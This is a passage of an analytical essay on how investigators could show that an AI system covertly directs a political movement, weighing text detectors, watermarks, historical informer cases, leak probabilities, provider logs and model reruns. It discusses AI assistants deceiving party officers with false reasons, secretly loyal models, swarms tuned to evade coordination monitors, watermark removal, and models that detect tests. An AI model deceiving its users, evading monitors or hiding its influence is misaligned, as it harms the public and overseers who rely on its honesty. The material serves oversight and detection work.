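The bound is a theorem, but the prediction that detection will get harder also assumes that better models write more like people, which lowers TV. Sadasivan and colleagues had some support for this assumption, since they estimated that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human web text. But it has not held for ordinary chatbot output. A detector can catch 97 percent of AI texts with almost no false positives only if TV is at least about 0.97 for those texts. This is probably because companies train chatbots to write in a distinctive, polished style, not to pass as a random member of the public. The imitation results suggest that a system that tried to pass as one could still lower TV.

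Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that an investigator often has many texts from one source. Suppose that a phrase appears in 60 percent of AI posts and 40 percent of human posts, and that nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.2, and someone judging a single post will be right 60 percent of the time. Someone who has 100 independent posts from one account, and answers "AI" if more than half contain the phrase, will be right about 98 percent of the time. The number of texts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it. More texts help unless TV is zero. In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

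This reply suits political movements because they publish constantly. Even if Pangram missed 45 percent of a party's AI-rewritten posts, it would flag the other 55 percent, whereas it usually flags only one human post in thousands. However, the proof assumes that a batch is either all human or all machine, and a party's output comes from dozens of people, some of whom use AI for some tasks. The investigator could estimate the proportion of AI text, but would then have to explain what a figure such as 40 percent meant.

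### Watermarks and labels

A watermark is a signal that the AI company deliberately puts into the text. In the scheme that Sadasivan and colleagues attacked, each word determines a secret "green list" of possible next words, and the model chooses from these lists more often than it would by chance. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone who knows the lists can detect it by counting the green words. Google's SynthID-Text, probably the best-known commercial watermark, also uses a secret key to bias word choice, but by a different method.

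Paraphrasing weakens this kind of watermark because it replaces the words. At a 1 percent false positive rate, detection of the green-list watermark fell from 99.8 percent to 81 or 55 percent after one paraphrase, depending on the paraphrasing model, and to below 20 percent after five. These figures may not hold for SynthID-Text. But any watermark requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model, and someone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

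Forgery is a greater danger in politics. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model a million times, estimated the green lists for 181 common words, and built a tool that helped a person write text that the detector classified as the model's. A rival could use something similar to frame the tenants' party. Some companies might instead store everything their models write and search the store for a suspicious text. That is even easier to abuse, because a rival could ask the chatbot to paraphrase the party's manifesto, and a search for the manifesto would then find a close match.

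Provenance labels are attached to a file and record which tools produced it. They suit images better than text, because copying a paragraph into a post leaves the label behind.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. It also requires people and organisations that use AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest to disclose this when they publish it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that these duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out ways to comply, but companies can choose whether to sign it.

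The disclosure duty would seldom expose an AI that secretly directs a movement. Article 50 exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility, so a party whose press officer checks all its leaflets need not label them. A movement hiding an AI's role would also have little reason to label its text honestly. The law may still help an investigator indirectly, because a regulator who finds unlabelled AI text has a reason to ask how the party produced it.

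### Slips and confessions

Careless operators have sometimes revealed AI-written posts that detectors missed. Chatbots used to refuse forbidden requests with a stock phrase, and some automated accounts posted the refusals unread. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Several of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. They followed those links to 1,140 accounts, which they named the fox8 botnet after one of the sites. The accounts used stolen selfies, followed one another and mainly promoted cryptocurrency. The text detectors of the time could not tell them from human accounts.

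Yang and Menczer started with the stock phrase, but they would have been wrong about three times in four if they had relied on it alone. They connected the accounts to each other through the links they shared. The method also depended on luck, because a simple filter for the phrase would have removed the clue.

No such slip became public during an experiment on Reddit. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The bots made more than a thousand comments over several months, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Their personas included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Reddit's spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts, according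 to a repost of the story by Administrata, but that did not tell the forum's members that the accounts were run by AI.

eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the experiment came to light because the researchers admitted it in an email to the moderators. The moderators told the forum in late April 2025, and the university gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

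These 34 accounts averaged about 30 or more comments each, so an investigator who suspected them would have had roughly the kind of sample that Chakraborty and colleagues have in mind. But the members had no reason to single them out. Detectors have improved since, and a platform that ran one on every account might now find a similar group sooner, though a director that wanted to stay hidden would not send the email.

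### What AI writing proves about direction

Even if the accuser proves that AI wrote much of what the tenants' party publishes, the party can reply that this is normal, and it will often be right. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, the detector Pangram flagged 14.9 percent of published abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and another detector, GPTZero, flagged 8.9 percent. Neither flagged any from 2013 to 2015, so most of the recent flags probably reflect real AI use. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) states its main finding in its title. Estimates depend on the detector. Of 500 newspaper articles in that study that Pangram labelled as AI-written, GPTZero labelled 108 as human. Politicians and their staff have the same reasons to save time as journalists and scientists, and a party with forty branches has many leaflets to write.

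A rough calculation shows that finding AI writing in a party's texts adds little to the case that an AI system directs the party. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of AI direction was 1 in 1,000 before anyone tested the texts, and that the tests would find AI writing in 90 percent of AI-directed parties and 60 percent of ordinary ones. Among a million such parties, an AI would direct 1,000, and 900 of those would test positive. Of the other 999,000, 599,400 would test positive too. An AI would therefore direct 900 of the 600,300 parties that test positive, or about 0.15 percent, up from 0.1 percent before testing.

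Finding AI writing in the party's texts raises the probability that an AI directs it from 0.1 to 0.15 percent. The evidence has a probability of 0.9 if the charge is true and 0.6 if it is false, so it is 1.5 times as probable if the charge is true. This figure is called the likelihood ratio. Even tests certain to find AI writing in every AI-directed party would raise the probability to only 0.17 percent, because so many ordinary parties also use AI. As more of them do, the ratio falls towards 1, at which point the evidence no longer changes the probability. This problem will probably grow with time, unlike a missing log or an outdated detector.

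Finding more AI-written leaflets adds little evidence that an AI directs the party, because the leaflets are not independent of one another. Once it is clear that the press office uses a chatbot, we would expect more AI-written leaflets whether or not an AI directs the party. An accuser with twenty leaflets, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, therefore should not multiply the ratios together to get a combined ratio of more than 3,000. Chakraborty and colleagues show that many texts can settle who wrote them, but that does not make authorship better evidence of who chose the party's aims.

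Provider logs might be 1,000 times more probable if the charge is true than if it is false, if they showed the system proposing the two-year plan before anyone in the party had mentioned it, and telling the secretary to give the committee a false reason. Such logs would raise the probability of the charge from the same 1 in 1,000 to about 50 percent. That is still short of proof, but it would justify an official inquiry, which no number of leaflets could do.

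On the same assumptions, failing to find AI writing is stronger evidence than finding it. An AI-directed party would test negative 10 percent of the time and an ordinary party 40 percent of the time, so a negative result cuts the probability that the party is AI-directed to about a quarter of what it was. The party could still be AI-directed, because an AI working through human proxies might leave all the writing to them, just as the Russian operators of the Latin American think tank seem to have left much of the research to local staff.

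Text could become better evidence if investigators could tell who had the ideas as well as who chose the words. Desai and colleagues tested this on stories that people had written in their own words using an AI model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model in the test, recognised the ideas as an AI's in 98 percent of cases, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 30 percent. Both models almost never attributed the ideas in fully human texts to an AI. It is not known whether this works for political memos, and political ideas circulate so widely that the same proposal may have several origins. If the secretary's memo argues for leaving the housing coalition and a model attributes the argument to an AI, the accuser has some evidence that she took advice, but she may have decided to leave the coalition before she asked for it.

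## Tracing human intermediaries back to one source

People carried out the aims of the tenants' party, whoever chose those aims. Suppose the accuser suspects that the AI system works through four of these people: the general secretary, the treasurer, the newsletter editor and the chair of the largest branch. Together they could get the two-year plan through the committee without the members seeing anything from the system. The accuser has to show that the four have a common source and that it is the AI system.

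Investigators have traced front people to human directors many times, usually by finding someone who knew about the arrangement or papers that someone had kept. Whether this would work against an AI director depends largely on how many people know about the AI's role.

### What connects a proxy to a director

Most kinds of evidence are much stronger against a witting proxy than against an unwitting one.

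| Evidence | If the proxy is witting | If the proxy is unwitting |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Payments that the proxy hides or lies about | An ordinary wage or donation, which the investigator must trace back through each payer |
| Instructions | Orders, often with a request for secrecy | Advice that the proxy took to be a colleague's or a chatbot's honest opinion |
| Shared accounts and devices | A private channel that only the proxies use | A common tool that may have millions of other users |
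| Timing | The proxy acts on news before it is public | The proxy acts soon after receiving advice, but might have acted anyway |
| Testimony | A confession that names the director | A sincere denial, with facts whose importance the proxy does not see |

Someone who knowingly acts for an AI system leaves traces by hiding it. A treasurer who knows whom she is serving may buy a second phone or invent a donor, and she will struggle to explain either innocently. A treasurer who doesn't know will do neither, but she also has no reason to obstruct an investigator and may hand over her phone. The investigator can ask her who first suggested leaving the housing coalition, when, and why. Suppose all four officers got the idea from an AI assistant in the same week. That alone proves little. But if the assistant gave each of them a different reason, and two of the reasons were false, the investigator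 has good evidence of a common source that none of the four knew about.

Payment records may be less useful for tracing a movement to an AI system than to a government. A secret police force pays its agents because they would not otherwise work for it. An AI system may have no money, and may need none if it can persuade people to volunteer. The absence of suspicious payments is therefore weak evidence that an AI system is not involved. There may still be payments made on the system's behalf, because somebody has to pay for its computing.

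### Why similar behaviour is weak evidence

Without documents or a confession, an investigator may look for signs of coordination in the suspects' behavior. Detectors of coordinated accounts generally search for activity so similar that the accounts are unlikely to be independent, according to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. If two accounts each post once a day at a random minute, they have a 1 in 1,440 chance of choosing the same minute on any given day, and about a 1 in 43 billion chance of doing so on five or more days out of thirty. An investigator who finds such a pair can be confident that something connects the two accounts.

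The two accounts may post at the same times because they are reacting to the same news. Suppose both belong to angry tenants who post within half an hour of a landlords' association's daily bulletin. Their chance of posting in the same minute on a given day is then 1 in 30, and their chance of five or more matches in thirty days is about 1 in 340. Two hundred such tenants make 19,900 pairs, so nearly 60 pairs would match this often without any coordination. The figure of 1 in 43 billion doesn't apply to people who share a grievance, because it assumed that the accounts behave independently.

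AI personas could weaken the signal further. In the adaptive swarms that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe, each persona keeps its own identity and memory and varies its tone and content. Local slang and irregular posting times would get the personas past detectors that rely on synchrony, and could make them look less coordinated than real tenants. The personas might also adapt locally and synchronise with a central node only occasionally, leaving an investigator few commands to trace.

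The paper recommends constant monitoring for unusual patterns because monitoring makes an attack harder and more expensive, although it predicts that attackers will train swarms to imitate the statistics of genuine grassroots campaigns. UBC's January press release about the paper, *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), still called full-scale swarms "theoretical". The attack on Hugging Face that July makes the technical part of the forecast easier to believe, though the agents were not trying to influence public opinion.

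A director that works through real people doesn't need to invent varied personas. The four officers of the tenants' party already have their own habits and turns of phrase, so the investigator may do better to look for shared mistakes. If the treasurer and the branch chair both claim that 11,400 flats in the city are empty, when the official figure is 14,100 and the wrong figure has never appeared in public, then one of them probably got it from the other, or both got it from the same source.

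Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want investigative journalism and whistleblower channels to supplement the technical signals. In older cases of hidden control, nearly all the evidence came from people and documents.

### Yevno Azef

Azef began informing for the Okhrana, the tsarist secret police, in 1893. Ten years later he became head of the Combat Organisation, the terrorist wing of Russia's Socialist Revolutionary Party. *The Sherlock Holmes of the Revolution* (Kronenhitter, 1967), an article in the CIA's in-house journal, describes how Vladimir Burtsev, a journalist and former terrorist, exposed Azef.

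In 1905 a veiled woman delivered a letter that named two police spies in the Combat Organisation, "a certain T." and Azef. The revolutionaries thought the letter was a police trick, because Azef was their chief organiser of assassinations. Azef recognised T. as Tatarov, who really was an informer, and pressed for an inquiry into him. The party had Tatarov killed.

Burtsev noticed that only Azef knew every team's plans, that he was almost never at an attack, and that he always escaped when the police arrested the others. Then Mikhail Bakai, a police agent who wanted to defect, told Burtsev that an informer code-named Raskin had betrayed his plan to the police. Only a few revolutionary leaders had known of the plan, and Azef was the only one in Warsaw at the time.

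When Burtsev's accusation reached the party's Central Committee in August 1908, the committee took action against Burtsev. Azef's deputy tried to reassure Burtsev by telling him in confidence what Azef had done for the party, which gave Burtsev more circumstantial evidence. Burtsev wanted stronger evidence, so he arranged to run into Alexei Lopukhin, a former director of the police, on a train from Berlin to Cologne. Shortly before Cologne, Lopukhin said that the only provocateur he had ever known about was an engineer named Azef.

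Burtsev had the charge set in type without naming Lopukhin, and three revered revolutionaries tried him for making unwarranted accusations. One of them suggested that Burtsev kill himself. Burtsev then broke his promise to Lopukhin and described their conversation, but some leaders suspected that Lopukhin was part of a police plot. The party sent Andrei Argunov to Petersburg to check. Lopukhin confirmed the story and added that Azef and a police general had pressed him to retract it, which would have been strange if Azef were innocent. In January 1909, more than three years after the letter, most of the Central Committee voted to have Azef killed. A minority still hoped that Azef could clear himself and won a delay, during which he escaped.

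Some of this story may be legend. Lauchlan (2005), in *Security Policing in Late Imperial Russia*, warns that the Okhrana's secrecy led to rumour, exaggeration and myth about it. *The Exposure of Azef, a Modern 'Judas'* (1997) argues that the revolutionaries probably coerced Lopukhin into giving evidence, and that historians should not rely only on Burtsev and the party's version. Coercion would make Lopukhin a less reliable witness, but the article does not dispute that Azef was a spy.

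The exposure also left open whether the police had been using Azef or he had been using them. While they were paying him, he organised the assassination of Vyacheslav Plehve, the interior minister and so nominally his own employer, and then that of the Tsar's uncle. He also betrayed many of his comrades to the police. He was loyal only to himself, according to ericlee.info's *Aseff*, a blog review of a biography by the historian Boris Nicolaevsky. Burtsev had proved that the head of the Combat Organisation was a police agent, but not that the police directed the organisation. Similarly, the accuser might prove that the general secretary secretly consults an AI system every day, and still not know whether she is using the system to run the party or the system is running it through her.

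An investigator with the four officers' cooperation could test for a common source without a confession, by deliberately creating a clue like the one about Raskin. Only a few people had known about Bakai's plan, so the leak narrowed the list of suspects. In the test, the secretary tells her AI assistant, and nobody else, a false story that a landlord is about to sell a building called Elm Court. If the branch chair's assistant later mentions the sale, information has passed between two conversations that should be separate. This would be strong evidence of a common source, though it would not show the source's purpose. If no other officer's assistant mentions the sale, the system may have no such channel, or it may have detected the test.

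### Roman Malinovsky

Malinovsky led the Bolshevik deputies in the Duma, the Russian parliament. He was also the Okhrana's best-paid agent, earning 8,000 roubles a year. Julius Martov, a leader of the rival Mensheviks, denounced him as a spy in January 1913, but Lenin refused to believe it. ericlee.info's *Aseff the Spy, Russian Terrorist and Police Stool* compares this to the Socialist Revolutionary leaders' insistence on Azef's innocence. However, Lenin also had reason to doubt Martov, who would gain from a Bolshevik scandal.

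In May 1914 a new deputy interior minister decided it was too risky to have a police agent in so prominent a position. Malinovsky resigned from the Duma, took 6,000 roubles and left the country. A Bolshevik commission then investigated the rumours. Two party members testified that they suspected he had betrayed them to the police. Malinovsky answered that the police had forced him to resign by threatening to publicise an old charge of attempted rape. The commission accepted this explanation, which accounted for his contact with the police and his sudden departure without making him a spy.

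After the revolution of February 1917, crowds raided the secret police offices, and people began to identify informers from the files. Accounts differ on how soon the files yielded evidence against Malinovsky, and Lenin continued to trust him for some time. At his trial in November 1918, Malinovsky did not deny the charges, and the authorities executed him the same day. By then, nearly six years had passed since Martov's accusation, and the state that had protected Malinovsky had collapsed.

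Malinovsky's conduct had revealed little because the police and Lenin wanted the same thing. The Okhrana had told him to keep the factions of the Russian social democrats from reuniting, and Lenin was trying to complete the split for his own reasons, so Malinovsky could carry out his orders largely by acting as a loyal Bolshevik. An AI system whose goals matched those of most party members would be just as hard to notice, and by the counterfactual test it might not be directing them on that question. An investigator would have learned more from how Malinovsky persuaded Lenin to appoint another police agent as editor of the newspaper Pravda, when Stalin was backing a different candidate.

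### The CIA's foundations

From the early 1950s, the CIA secretly paid for much of the international work of the US National Student Association. It also funded the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which organised conferences for anti-communist intellectuals and supported magazines such as Encounter in London. The money passed through private foundations, some of which existed only on paper. Most of the student association's members did not know about the money. The CIA called the student leaders who did know "witting" and had them sign secrecy agreements.

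The first public clue came from a tax inquiry into charitable foundations. In 1964 Wright Patman, the congressman investigating them, announced that the CIA had used one as a conduit, and he named several others that had given that foundation money. The press soon lost interest. In April 1966 the New York Times reported that the CIA had supported Encounter. The magazine's editors replied that they knew of no such backing. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith and three other well-known figures vouched for the independence of the Congress for Cultural Freedom.

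The student association's secret came out because its president told Michael Wood, who raised funds for it and had signed no secrecy agreement. Wood took financial records to the magazine Ramparts, whose reporters could compare the donors with the foundations that Patman had named. The association admitted the CIA's role in February 1967, just before Ramparts published. That May, Thomas Braden, who had run the CIA division responsible, defended the programme in the Saturday Evening Post and wrote that one CIA agent had become an editor of Encounter. Public proof came about three years after Patman's announcement and about fifteen years after the first payments.

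Even then, the accounts showed who had paid but not who had made the decisions, as with the American money behind the contras' offensives. Many of the intellectuals said they would have written the same essays without the CIA's money, and some were surely right.

### Whether an AI director leaves such evidence

Defectors, police files and account books exposed these directors, and stolen documents exposed the FBI's COINTELPRO programme. American activists in the 1960s suspected that the government was infiltrating their movements. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* (2024) describes how burglars confirmed this suspicion by taking documents from an FBI office and giving them to the press.

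Lopukhin and Bakai knew about informers because they had worked for the police. The closest equivalent for an AI system is the staff of the company that runs it, who can see far more than the public can but may never have looked at the secretary's conversations. A witting proxy, if there is one, could also confess. But Malinovsky and Azef worked for the police, an organisation that many people had joined and some, like Bakai, had come to hate. An AI system that keeps all its proxies unwitting has no knowing accomplice who could change sides.

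Files may be easier to obtain now than in 1917. The Okhrana kept records because it had to pay and supervise its agents, and the public saw them only after a revolution. An AI system may not keep records itself, but the company that runs it often keeps logs, and a court can order the company to produce documents. Any payments will also leave financial records.

### How often insiders talk

People often reject a claim of secret control on the ground that somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how likely that is. Suppose *N* people know a secret, and each has the same small probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. They all keep it for a year with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability of a leak in that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats this figure as a constant yearly rate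 of leaks. Over *t* years, the probability of at least one leak is then

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

To estimate *p*, Grimes assumed that each of three real scandals had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. The lowest estimate, about 4 in a million, came from PRISM, the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. It was based on 30,000 staff at the National Security Agency and six years of secrecy. The Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, gave nearly the same figure. The highest estimate, 245 in a million, came from the FBI's use of unsound forensic science, which involved about 500 people over six years.

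Grimes used the lowest figure to show that even very discreet people could not keep an enormous secret. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known that the moon landings were fake, the chance of a leak would have passed 95 percent in less than four years. The formula gives a much lower chance for small groups. The table shows the chance of at least one leak in 25 years.

| People who know | At 4.09 in a million per person per year | At 245 in a million per person per year |
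|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 100 | 1% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 99.6% |

Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, points out that at the lower rate a conspiracy of 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. Silence is therefore very weak evidence of the tenants' party's innocence. If ten people knew that an AI system was directing the party, the probability that none of them would talk in 25 years would be 99.9 percent at the lower rate. If there was nothing to tell, it would be 100 percent, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1.

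The estimates of *p* are shaky, and critics said so within days. One, in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), called the input values "completely unsupportable" and the equations flawed. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the equations for groups whose size changes over time but left the version above, for a group of constant size, unchanged.

A more basic problem is that Grimes used only conspiracies that had come to light. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody knows how many have stayed hidden, so *p* may be too high. Grimes admits this but thinks his other assumptions more than make up for it. For example, he counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency as insiders. If only 1,000 knew about PRISM, the same calculation would give a *p* of about 123 in a million, thirty times higher. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and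 nobody knows which is larger.

Hagen also argues that the scandals do not fit the model. Drawing on the philosopher M Dentith, he notes that the people who exposed them had not taken part in them. The Tuskegee researchers even published their findings in medical journals. Hagen accepts, though, that all three whistleblowers worked inside the institutions, which gave them access an outsider would lack. The person most likely to expose an AI director may therefore be an employee who, like Snowden, comes across something odd, rather than a proxy with a guilty conscience.

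A leak can also fail to expose a conspiracy, although the model assumes that one is enough to end it. The Socialist Revolutionaries received a true leak about Azef in 1905 and ignored it. Hagen mentions several confessions about famous assassinations that never led to the theories being accepted as fact, and adds that many such confessions are clearly dubious. An accuser with a single anonymous message from inside an AI company would face the same doubt.

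*N* counts only people who know the secret. If all four officers of the tenants' party are unwitting and nobody at the AI company has noticed anything, *N* is zero. The model then gives no chance of a leak, even if the party has 50,000 members and no matter how long the system directs it. Exposure would have to come from outsiders, like the burglars at the FBI office, whom the model doesn't include.

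### Payment records and company staff

Banks, payment processors and cloud-computing firms keep payment records for their own reasons, whether or not anyone knows the secret, and a party may have to declare its donors. An investigator could find out who pays for the secretary's AI account, whether the same customer pays for the treasurer's, and whether the party's large donors also took advice from the system. Patman's inquiry shows how a routine audit can produce names that become useful years later. But payment records will normally lead only to a person or a company. If one landlord pays for all four accounts, suspicion shifts from the system to the landlord. If each officer pays for an ordinary subscription, the records show only that they use the same product as many other people.

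The AI company's staff are the most promising source. The company can make them insiders during an investigation by assigning them to look, but they might not speak. For ten people to have an even chance of exposing the secret within five years, *p* would have to be about 1.5 percent a year, more than 3,000 times Grimes's lowest estimate. Whistleblower protection laws are meant to raise this probability by making it less risky to talk.

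California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

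The law fits the case of the tenants' party badly. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. This includes incidents in which a model escapes the control of its developer or user, but persuading a party to leave a housing coalition causes no deaths or destruction. The employee would have a stronger case if the company had made misleading public statements about how well it controlled such risks, because the act forbids that.

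SB 53 also does not protect employees who report to journalists, so going to a magazine, as Wood did with Ramparts, would be riskier than writing to the attorney general. California's general whistleblower law may protect someone who reports a crime, such as a breach of election rules, to the authorities. A legislature could close much of this gap by adding covert political influence to the dangers that employees may report. It could do little about an open-weight model running on a computer in the party's office, because no company employee would see it being used.

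## Showing that the AI, and not its operator, made the decisions

Suppose the investigator obtains the AI account records of the four officers of the tenants' party. The records show that one assistant advised all four to leave the housing coalition and gave them false reasons. The party changed course on the assistant's advice, but someone else may have decided what the assistant would advise. A lobbyist who wanted to stop AI licensing could have set up the assistant and written its instructions, and the officers would have received the same replies.

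Investigators who have traced influence campaigns to a source have so far found people behind them. Before Israel's election in October 2026, the watchdog FakeReporter examined more than 100 accounts that used AI-generated profile pictures, praised the far-right party Otzma Yehudit and attacked its rivals. The messages were so uniform that FakeReporter suspected AI was running the accounts. But the accounts all connected to a few genuine ones tied to the party's campaign, and FakeReporter linked the network to the campaign manager's office, according to Ynet's *Ben-Gvir’s secret online army*.

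In the earlier calculation, provider logs with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raised the probability of the charge from 1 in 1,000 to about 50 percent. That calculation left out the possibility that a human operator, such as the lobbyist, gave the orders. Suppose that people secretly steer parties through AI assistants nine times as often as misaligned systems do so by themselves, and that the logs would look the same either way. The probability that a misaligned system is responsible is then only about 9 percent, and the probability that a person is responsible is about 82 percent. More logs of the same kind could never raise the first figure above 10 percent, so the investigator needs evidence that would look different if a person had given the orders.

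### Where the aim could have come from

The assistant's advice against licensing has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Who chose the aim | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's tool | The lobbyist who runs the assistant | His instructions, and the replies he threw away |
| Secret loyalty | Someone who influenced the model's training | Training data, and whom the advice benefits |
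| Loose brief | An operator set a broad goal, such as making the party influential, and the system worked out the rest | The brief, and the reasoning that led from it to licensing |
| Misaligned aim | Nobody | Advice that no instruction or deliberate training explains |

The term "secret loyalty" comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. They warn that people inside an AI company could build systems that appear to serve their users but covertly work for one person or a small group. They worry mainly that such systems could help someone seize a state, but a secretly loyal assistant could also steer a party. In that case, as with a misaligned system, the general secretary's logs would contain no order to oppose licensing.

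An investigator could try to separate these two explanations by finding a case where the suspected master and the system have conflicting aims. Suppose copies of the assistant are advising on a law that gives the company's founder a monopoly but lets inspectors shut the model down at any time. A system loyal to the founder should favour the law, but one trying to avoid human control should oppose it. If both aims lead to the same choice on every question the party faces, the party's decisions alone can't show which explanation is right.

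Training records would be better evidence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to hide this. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its parameters and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query it failed. But the teams knew there was something to find, and nobody had tampered with the training data, as a founder who had planted a loyalty in an AI would have good reason to do.

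### What a provider can see

In one respect, it should be easier to rule out a hidden operator behind an AI system than behind a human proxy. A lobbyist can give a treasurer instructions in a café and leave no record, but he can influence a model only through its training or its inputs. An investigator who has the model and all its inputs therefore also has any instructions the lobbyist gave it. The instructions may be hard to recognise, for example if the lobbyist put them in an article that he knew the model would read.

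Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's model Claude, and shows how much of an operation the inputs can reveal. A social media company usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic could see people planning campaigns, choosing targets and writing material before they posted anything. It could not see what happened after the material left Claude, and had to rely on public research and other companies for that.

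In several cases the records show clearly that people had chosen the aims. A Kenyan user had decided on the messages before opening Claude, and ordered tweets in batches of exactly 50 to look like spontaneous support for the energy minister. Across hundreds of sessions, another user's doctrine file gave Claude the same mission, to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The file named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended readers of the work, and Anthropic linked the operation to UAE officials with high confidence.

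The operation closest to the tenants' party served the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition movement in exile. Its members shared an AI agent whose long-term memory files listed approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. One member had loaded the movement's founding doctrine into the agent's memory, and a committee approved the output. An outsider watching the agent at work might have missed this and thought it was acting for itself. Anthropic could not verify how much control the movement's leadership had.

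Logs often identify the operator but not the client. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which changed its politics to suit whoever was paying, but could not confirm who had paid. In Bangladesh, one man used 29 Claude accounts to invent news stories that favoured the Awami League, and Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or funded him. An investigator who found the lobbyist's instructions to the assistant might likewise never learn who hired the lobbyist.

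They can also point to the wrong customer. The same report describes hackers who stole other customers' access keys, including one who mixed his requests with those of the rightful owners. It also describes fraudulent resellers who sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent their customers' requests to a different model. If the tenants' party had bought its assistant from such a reseller, Anthropic would truthfully say that it had no record of the conversations, and the accuser might wrongly suspect a cover-up.

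None of the nine cases involved an AI system with a political aim of its own. This is only weak evidence that no such system exists, because Anthropic was looking for users who broke its rules. The general secretary doesn't break any rules by asking how her party should vote on a coalition, so a search for misuse could miss her account even if the assistant were deceiving her.

### Instructions, memory and reruns

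The investigator needs to check the assistant's full records for rejected replies as well as for who first brought up licensing, because the lobbyist could have chosen the policy by selecting among the replies. Suppose he never mentioned licensing, and on 3 April the assistant proposed opposing it. If he asked for a strategy forty times and sent the party the only reply that attacked licensing, the idea came from the model but the decision was his. The investigator would learn this from the thirty-nine rejected replies.

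The assistant's stored memory may explain why its advice stayed the same for months. In the operations that Anthropic studied, the people producing content coordinated largely through standing files and did not need to know one another. The same could be true of the four officers of the tenants' party if their assistants shared a file. Suppose the file contains the line "AI licensing is the main threat to tenants". The line is an instruction if the lobbyist typed it, but the aim may have begun with the system if the assistant added it on its own after a conversation about broken boilers. Because the assistant might instead have been summarising an order, the investigator needs the file's edit history and the conversations behind it, including any that were deleted.

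The most informative test is to rerun the decision. The investigator restores the version of the model the party was using, with the same memory and documents, and asks it the 3 April question again. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the investigator asks 100 times, then changes one thing and asks another 100 times. The results might look like this.

| What the investigator changes | Runs out of 100 that advise leaving the coalition |
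|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 |
| Removes the lobbyist's standing instructions | 78 |
| Removes the whole memory file | 15 |
| Removes only the line about licensing | 17 |

These figures would suggest that the assistant's advice to leave came mainly from the line about licensing, not from the lobbyist's instructions. If the first row had shown 3 runs instead of 80, the investigator would suspect that someone had picked out a rare reply. If the assistant still gave that advice in about 80 runs without any instructions or memory, the slant would probably be in the model itself. The investigator would then run the same test on the developer's earlier models to find out when the slant appeared and what had changed in training.

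A gap of 2 runs in 100 could be chance, but it is also compatible with a real effect of up to about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 runs of each version, the upper limit would be about 6 points. Testing each decision separately, starting from that day's records, is also better than simulating a six-month campaign. Small differences early in a simulation would change everything that followed, and the investigator could no longer tell which change had mattered.

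The system might recognise that it is being tested, as with the earlier test of its aim. The other obstacles are mostly practical. The provider must have kept the old model, the inputs and the versions of the memory file, and must let someone use them. A law could require providers to do both.

### Why a confession proves little

The assistant's own account may not be reliable evidence of who made the decisions, even if it says that it opposed licensing to protect itself and that nobody told it to. An assistant in a new conversation normally remembers nothing of an earlier one except what its memory file contains, so its account of what it intended in April may be a plausible story built from the question and the documents available to it. By contrast, when Lopukhin identified Azef as a police agent, he was recalling something he had learned as director of the police, and he was taking a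 serious risk.

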